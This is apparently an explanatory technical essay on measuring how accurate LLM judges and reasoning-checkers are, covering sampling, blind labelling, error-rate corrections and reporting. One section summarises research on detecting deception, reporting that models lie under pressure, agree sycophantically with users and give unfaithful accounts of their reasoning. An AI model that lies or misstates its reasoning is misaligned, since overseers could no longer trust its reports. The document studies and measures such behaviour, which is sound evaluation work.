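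For example, a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 80% has a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. Tripling this gives 48, which corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%. A doctor who read the inflated figures would expect the test to miss about 13 of every 100 patients with the disease, when it would really miss 20.

Rutjes and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of Bias and Variation in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, found a higher factor, 4.9, for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people. But the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so their data are also compatible with no inflation.

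A glaring inserted error in a test of a checker is like a severe case in a study of a medical test, and a textbook solution is like a healthy volunteer. Both halves of the test set matter, because realistic errors won't correct an inflated specificity if all the sound traces are tidy. Some models, for example, have rejected correct but unusual solutions to simple equations.

A developer can't use the medical factor to correct her own results, because the inflation can be far larger than in medicine, and there may be none when the inserted errors are deliberately difficult. If specificity stays the same, the ratio changes by the same factor as the odds of detecting an error. In Wu and colleagues' results, these odds fell by a factor of about 20 for gemma-3 on multiplication and about 180 for Qwen2.5 on Sudoku. The gap in the peer-review study corresponds to a factor of roughly 7 to 12.

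The comparison with severe patients is imperfect because they have the real disease, while an inserted error may differ from every error a model makes. The medical remedy still applies: testing people as they arrive at the clinic and then establishing who was ill. For a checker, this means running it on a model's outputs as they come and labelling which ones contain errors, though that may not be possible.

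### When nobody can label the real outputs

A careful reader can usually label arithmetic correctly. Labeling is harder when it depends on why a model wrote something, as it does for faithfulness and deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. They need outputs that someone can confidently call deceptive or honest, and a false statement alone doesn't show deception, since the model may simply be wrong.

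They give several reasons why it is hard to label an answer as deceptive with confidence. A model may produce a misleading answer as a reflex, without any plan to mislead. A model playing a role may be writing what its character would say. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so contradictory answers to two prompts don't prove that either was a lie. They consider several workarounds and judge them useful but insufficient on their own.

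In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published on Anthropic's research blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training lie detectors on lies that ordinary models produced themselves would give better results. Earlier detectors had mostly trained on artificial lies, or on models specially trained to deceive. The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. The lies were only partly natural, because the researchers put the models under pressure with threats, roles or misleading cues, and in one setting told them to lie.

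To label an answer, Hopkins and colleagues asked the model the question neutrally, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction between the two answers. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information about the case and changed about 25% of the labels. In a setting that tested whether models judged a message differently when it was presented as their own, it changed 46%. Hopkins and colleagues say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels.

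Some of the original labels in the tests of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken view, were wrong because they counted every change toward the user's view as sycophantic. A hint sometimes changed the model's answer at random, either toward that view or away from it. The hint-based tests of faithfulness described earlier have the same weakness unless the tester also measures how often the answer changes without a hint.

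Hopkins and colleagues trained detectors based on Google's Gemma-3 models on half the types of lie and tested them on every type. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50. On the types of lie used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types, it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model.

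Results on one type of lie didn't always carry over to another, even though models had produced the lies themselves. A detector trained on false claims of inability in one task did well on false claims of inability at chess, but one trained on factual lies did badly on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned surface features of each setting. A checker tested on natural errors could have the same problem if all the errors came from one kind of task.

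One example from Hopkins and colleagues shows why better labelling may not be enough. A model had to choose the best way to record the size, number and weight of fish. Earlier examples had taught it that a star marked the correct option, but here the star was next to a wrong one, "a graph". The model chose the graph and explained that graphs suit numerical measurements, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues labelled this as a lie about its reasoning, but they acknowledge that the part of the model that produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's effect. If so, the explanation was unfaithful but not a lie, and no reader could tell the difference from the text.

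A large model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply prompted to identify lies. It may detect them very well, but GPT-5 decided which answers counted as lies, so some of the agreement could come from two language models interpreting ambiguous cases the same way. More examples with the same kind of label couldn't settle the question.

In such cases, models that a tester has edited or instructed may be the only source of confident labels. If a detector misses a lie that the tester instructed a model to tell, that shows a weakness in the detector. But even if it catches every such lie, the tester can't estimate how often it would catch unprompted lies, because she has no labelled sample of them.

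Reasoning-checkers are usually in a better position, because experts can label many natural errors with some effort. An expert can work through a long proof, and two experts can discuss a disputed step. The developer should record the traces on which the experts remain undecided instead of dropping them. Reporting results only for the traces that were easy to label would remove the difficult cases again, this time from real outputs.

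## Measuring error rates on real outputs and keeping fixtures current

Imagine that the developer's checker flags all 50 flawed traces in her fixtures. It could still miss some traces of the same kind. If its miss rate is m, the chance of flagging 50 out of 50 is (1 − m)⁵⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A checker with a miss rate above the bound would get a perfect score less than one time in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% would require testing 299 flawed traces with no misses.

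The calculation assumes that the 50 traces are independent random draws from one source. If they are ten rewordings of each of five errors, and the checker treats all rewordings of an error alike, she has only five independent results and the bound is 45%. The bound also holds only for that source. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026), a paper on model judges in biomedicine, points out that generated fixtures may be a biased sample of natural errors. To find the miss rate on a model's real outputs, she has to sample those outputs.

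### Defining the claim and drawing the sample

The developer should first write down which outputs her claim covers, naming the model and its version, the prompt, the sampling settings, the tasks and the period. For example, the claim might cover every solution that one version of a model wrote to users' arithmetic problems in September.

These details matter because a checker's error rates can vary a lot between groups of traces. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, cite an analysis of three judges that graded runs by web agents. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that length may not be the only cause. Still, testing these judges only on short runs would have greatly overestimated the share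 of successes they recognise on long ones.

Next, she lists every trace that fits the description and picks from the list with a random number generator. Taking the first 200 would favour whichever users were active that day. She should keep empty and truncated traces in the list, and count the cases where the checker gives no verdict. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, used as a judge, gave no usable verdict for 30 of 210 answers, all of them to the same three questions. A checker that fails on difficult traces will look better than it is if the developer leaves those traces out without reporting them.

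Several solutions to the same problem are not independent. Suppose the sample has eight solutions to each of 125 problems, and the checker's errors on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for panels of judges, the 1,000 traces give about as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 323 independent ones. She can avoid this by taking one solution per problem, or allow for it by resampling whole problems when she computes her intervals, as Zhu did. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between systems 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% when the analysis grouped tasks by repository.

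She should also fix the sample size in advance. If she keeps checking a 95% interval and stops when it looks good, it will miss the true error rate more than 5% of the time. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after each of up to 3,000 results. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the runs. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

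*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labels for each condition being compared. That is a minimum for correcting average scores. Measuring sensitivity requires more labels, because only flawed traces count towards it. If 10% of traces are flawed, a random sample of 30 will contain about three flawed ones.

### Labelling without the checker's verdict

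As in the audit of assumptions, the labellers should not see the checker's verdict. Their written definition of a sound trace should include examples. Chehbouni and colleagues' paper on the validity of model judges describes a review of twenty years of human evaluation. The review found vague instructions, often without examples, that raters interpreted differently.

At least two people should label each trace separately, and the developer should measure their agreement before they discuss anything. Raw agreement can be misleading when flawed traces are rare. If two labellers each mark 20 of 200 traces as flawed, and 12 of those traces are the same, they agree on 184 traces, or 92%. But when one marks a trace as flawed, the other agrees only 60% of the time, and Cohen's kappa is 0.56.

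A third person can then settle the disagreements. If some traces remain undecided, the developer can calculate the results once with those traces counted as sound and once with them counted as flawed. If the two results are close, the undecided traces don't matter much.

Labelling mistakes bias the checker's measured error rates as well as making them less precise. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that rates calculated from imperfect labels describe agreement with the labeller, not correctness. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are flawed, and a checker has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. A labeller recognises every flawed trace but also marks 5% of the sound ones as flawed, independently of the checker. The checker flags about 64 of the 145 traces labelled as flawed, so its measured sensitivity is only 44%. The developer can correct for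 the labeller's errors if they are independent of the checker's and she knows their rates, but she would need a more careful set of labels to measure those rates.

### One thousand real traces

The table shows the same invented example with perfect labels:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the 150 flags (40%) are right. On the developer's fixtures, the checker's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.98. At those rates, it would have flagged 98 flawed traces and 18 sound ones, so about 84% of its flags would have been right.

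Most of this difference comes from specificity. There are nine times as many sound traces as flawed ones, so even a small rate of false rejection produces many false alarms. The share of correct flags also depends on the model that writes the traces. If a better model wrote only 20 flawed traces in 1,000, the same checker would flag 12 of them along with 98 sound ones, and 11% of its flags would be correct.

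Overall accuracy is no better as a summary. The checker is right on 870 traces, or 87%, but a program that passed everything would be right on 90%. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or Youden's J, which is their sum minus 1. Neither measure depends on the share of flawed traces. The checker's J is 0.5 and its balanced accuracy is 75%, compared with a balanced accuracy of 50% for the program that passes everything.

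The developer will rarely be able to label 1,000 traces. With a random 200, she would expect about 20 flawed traces, and her estimates would be much less certain:

| Labelled traces | Sensitivity, 95% interval | Specificity, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 39% to 78% | 85% to 94% |
| 1,000 | 50% to 69% | 88% to 92% |

These are Wilson intervals, which are standard for proportions, calculated as if the sample rates matched the true rates. Even the smaller sample is large enough to rule out the fixture scores.

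### Estimating how many traces are flawed

Developers often use a checker to estimate how often a model reasons badly. The share of traces the checker flags is a poor estimate because it leaves out the flawed traces the checker missed and includes the sound ones it flagged. In the example, 10% of traces are flawed, but the checker flags 15%.

If sensitivity and specificity are known, the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects this. It comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

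true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the real error rates, this gives (0.15 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 10%, which is correct. With the fixture rates, it gives 0.13 / 0.96 ≈ 13.5%.

Ameur and colleagues derived a formula for the bias that results from borrowing error rates from another source:

bias = (θ(s − s₀) + (1 − θ)(t₀ − t)) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

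Here θ is the true share of flawed traces, s and t are the real sensitivity and specificity, and s₀ and t₀ are the values borrowed from the fixtures. In the example, the borrowed sensitivity lowers the estimate by 4.0 points because the developer doesn't allow for all the missed flawed traces. The borrowed specificity raises it by 7.5 points because she counts many false alarms as real errors, so the estimate is 3.5 points too high overall. If 17.4% of traces had been flawed, the two mistakes would have cancelled and the estimate would have been right by luck. A plausible estimate is therefore not evidence that the borrowed rates are right.

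#### When the correction helps

Even with error rates from the right model, the correction adds uncertainty. Assume the developer has labelled a random 200 traces and run the checker on another 1,000 from the same period. She can estimate the share of flawed traces in three ways, with these approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Share of flawed traces among the 200 labels | 10% ± 4.2 points |
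| Rogan–Gladen correction | 10% ± 10.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 10% ± 3.8 points |

The correction does worse than the labels alone because it divides by J. With a J of 0.5, any uncertainty in the flagged rate and the error rates doubles. Lee and colleagues found something similar on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. None of the seven judge models they tested there was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone.

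Prediction-powered inference takes its estimate from the labelled traces and uses the checker's verdicts only to adjust it. If the checker flags a larger share of the unlabelled traces than of the labelled ones, the estimate goes up a little. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. In the example, it makes the estimate from 200 labels as precise as one from about 235 labels alone. The squared correlation between this checker's verdicts and the labels is 0.18. Arawjo recommends at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge at all below about 0.2.

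The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the share of flawed traces has changed since the labelling. If the checker flags 24% of the next month's traces and its error rates are unchanged, the formula gives 28%, which is correct. The simplest form of prediction-powered inference would subtract the old five-point gap between the flagged and flawed shares, giving 19%. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains valid here, as long as the error rates are the same.

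A checker's error rates on fixtures may not match its error rates on real traces, especially if the traces come from a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

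Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. A developer who wants to compare two models' reasoning therefore needs labels for both.

### Labelling the traces that passed

A developer can't measure a checker's sensitivity by labeling only the flagged traces, though this saves effort because someone is reviewing them anyway. In the example, she would learn that 60 of the 150 flags are right, but she would not find any of the 40 flawed traces among the 850 that passed. Her labels would give a sensitivity of 60 out of 60, or 100%, and any other checker would get 100% too.

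She also needs a random sample of the traces that passed. A sample of 200 would contain about nine flawed ones (200 × 40 / 850 ≈ 9.4). Each sampled trace represents 4.25 of the 850 that passed, so nine flawed traces suggest about 38 false acceptances. She would then estimate sensitivity as 60 / (60 + 38) ≈ 61%, close to the true 60%. Uncertainty in the count of nine alone gives a range of roughly 46% to 75%.

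This method labels every flagged trace but fewer than a quarter of the others, so the developer can't treat the 350 labelled traces as one random sample. Nearly 20% of them are flawed, about twice the share among all traces. Chen and colleagues' formulas assume that the choice of traces to label depends on neither the verdict nor the true label. When it does depend on the verdict, weighting each labelled trace by one over its chance of selection corrects for this, as in the calculation above. Ameur and colleagues' method uses such weights. The developer must choose the traces at random and know their chances of selection, so she can't replace the random sample with traces that looked suspicious.

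By the same calculation as for the fixtures, up to 1.5% of the passed traces (about 13 of the 850) could be flawed even if she found none in the 200.

### What to report

Recent guidelines overlap on most of what a report should contain. Fiedler's checklist includes whether the result is raw or corrected, where the error rates came from, and what kinds of randomness the intervals cover. It also includes sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and the difference in J when the report compares two models. Arawjo adds how the researchers chose the items to label and whether they kept those items separate from the data used to develop the judge.

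Separate rates for the two kinds of error are more useful than one combined rate. Zhu's judge checked whether answers contained specific scientific claims, and 4.7% of its verdicts were wrong. It marked 10.4% of absent claims as present, but only 0.1% of present claims as absent. Zhu also learned what to fix from a breakdown by item, since five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors.

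This information is still necessary when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, the judge and the human raters had a kappa of 0.81, which researchers often describe as almost perfect. But about 37% of significance tests on the judge's raw verdicts found a difference that did not exist, because the judge was biased. Arawjo is also wary of perfect agreement on a small sample. One suggestion is to add two invented disagreements, one in each direction, to the labelled data for each condition before calculating a correction, and to disclose them.

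For the example, the developer could write:

> We randomly sampled 1,000 of the solutions that the model (exact version) wrote for users' arithmetic problems in September, one per problem. Two people labelled each solution without seeing the checker's verdict. The checker flagged 60% of the flawed solutions (95% interval 50% to 69%) and passed 90% of the sound ones (88% to 92%). It gave a verdict on every solution. We have not tested the checker on other models or subjects.

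She should add the labellers' agreement and, if the checker contains a judge, its version, prompt and settings.

### Keeping recordings current

Each recorded response needs the model's exact version, the full prompt, the settings and the date. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) ask for the same details in *LLJ Cards*, their documentation template for evaluations with model judges. They note that companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, and that some studies identify their judge only as "ChatGPT". Without a version and a date, the developer can't tell which recordings a model change has made obsolete.

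A tester should record a judge's replies again when she changes the judge or its prompt, because the recordings stand in for that particular judge. An old recorded trace with a correct label is still a valid test, since the checker should give the right verdict on that text whoever wrote it, but it no longer shows what the current model writes. If she replaces the trace with a new response to the same problem, someone has to label the new text, because a newer model may have correctly solved a problem that the old one got wrong.

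When the model that writes the traces changes, she should draw and label a new sample, because the flagged rate alone can't show what has happened. If the rate rises from 15% to 20%, the share of flawed traces may have doubled from 10% to 20%, or the model may have started to format sound solutions in a way that the checker misreads, lowering the checker's specificity from 90% to about 84%. Labels can distinguish these explanations. A rise like this is a good reason to draw a sample early, even if the company that runs the model hasn't announced a change.

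The correct verdicts don't depend on the judge, so the developer can test a new judge on traces that people have already labelled. But if she uses those traces to pick the best of many judges or prompts, she will need newly labelled traces to measure the error rate of the one she picks.

### Adding failures without spoiling the measurement

Each mistake the checker makes on a real output should become a fixture, with its label and a note of where it came from. It helps to pair the fixture with a changed problem that reverses the label, as described earlier. For "48 − 2 = 46, 46 + 10 = 56", the changed problem could be about a shop that sold two apples.

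A developer can't measure a checker's sensitivity on a collection of its past failures. The checker originally missed every flawed trace in the collection and should catch them all after repairs, so neither result estimates its sensitivity on new traces.

For that, she needs a separate sample that nobody has used to improve the checker. If she labels 400 traces, she could study 200 freely and set the other 200 aside until she needs a measurement. Arawjo warns that adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at even a few disagreements makes the results on those traces unreliable. Once she changes the code in response to the checker's mistakes on the reserved sample, those traces belong with the fixtures, and she needs new ones for the next measurement.

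Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues also ask developers to plan how often they will re-evaluate a judge in regular use. The schedule below is a reasonable starting point. The checks in the first three rows can run many times a day, while those in the last two take human time.

| Test | Code change | New judge or judge prompt | New model writing the traces | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted and fake judges, with simulated faults | run | run | add any new output format, then run | run |
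| Labelled fixtures, including past failures | run with recorded judge replies | run with the new judge | run | run with the live judge |
| Recorded judge replies | replay | record again | record replies for the new traces | replay |
| About ten live traces, read by a person | only if the input or output format changes | run | run | run |
| Random sample with blind labels, including passed traces | not needed | run the new judge on existing labelled traces | draw and label a new sample | measure on a sample nobody has used for tuning |
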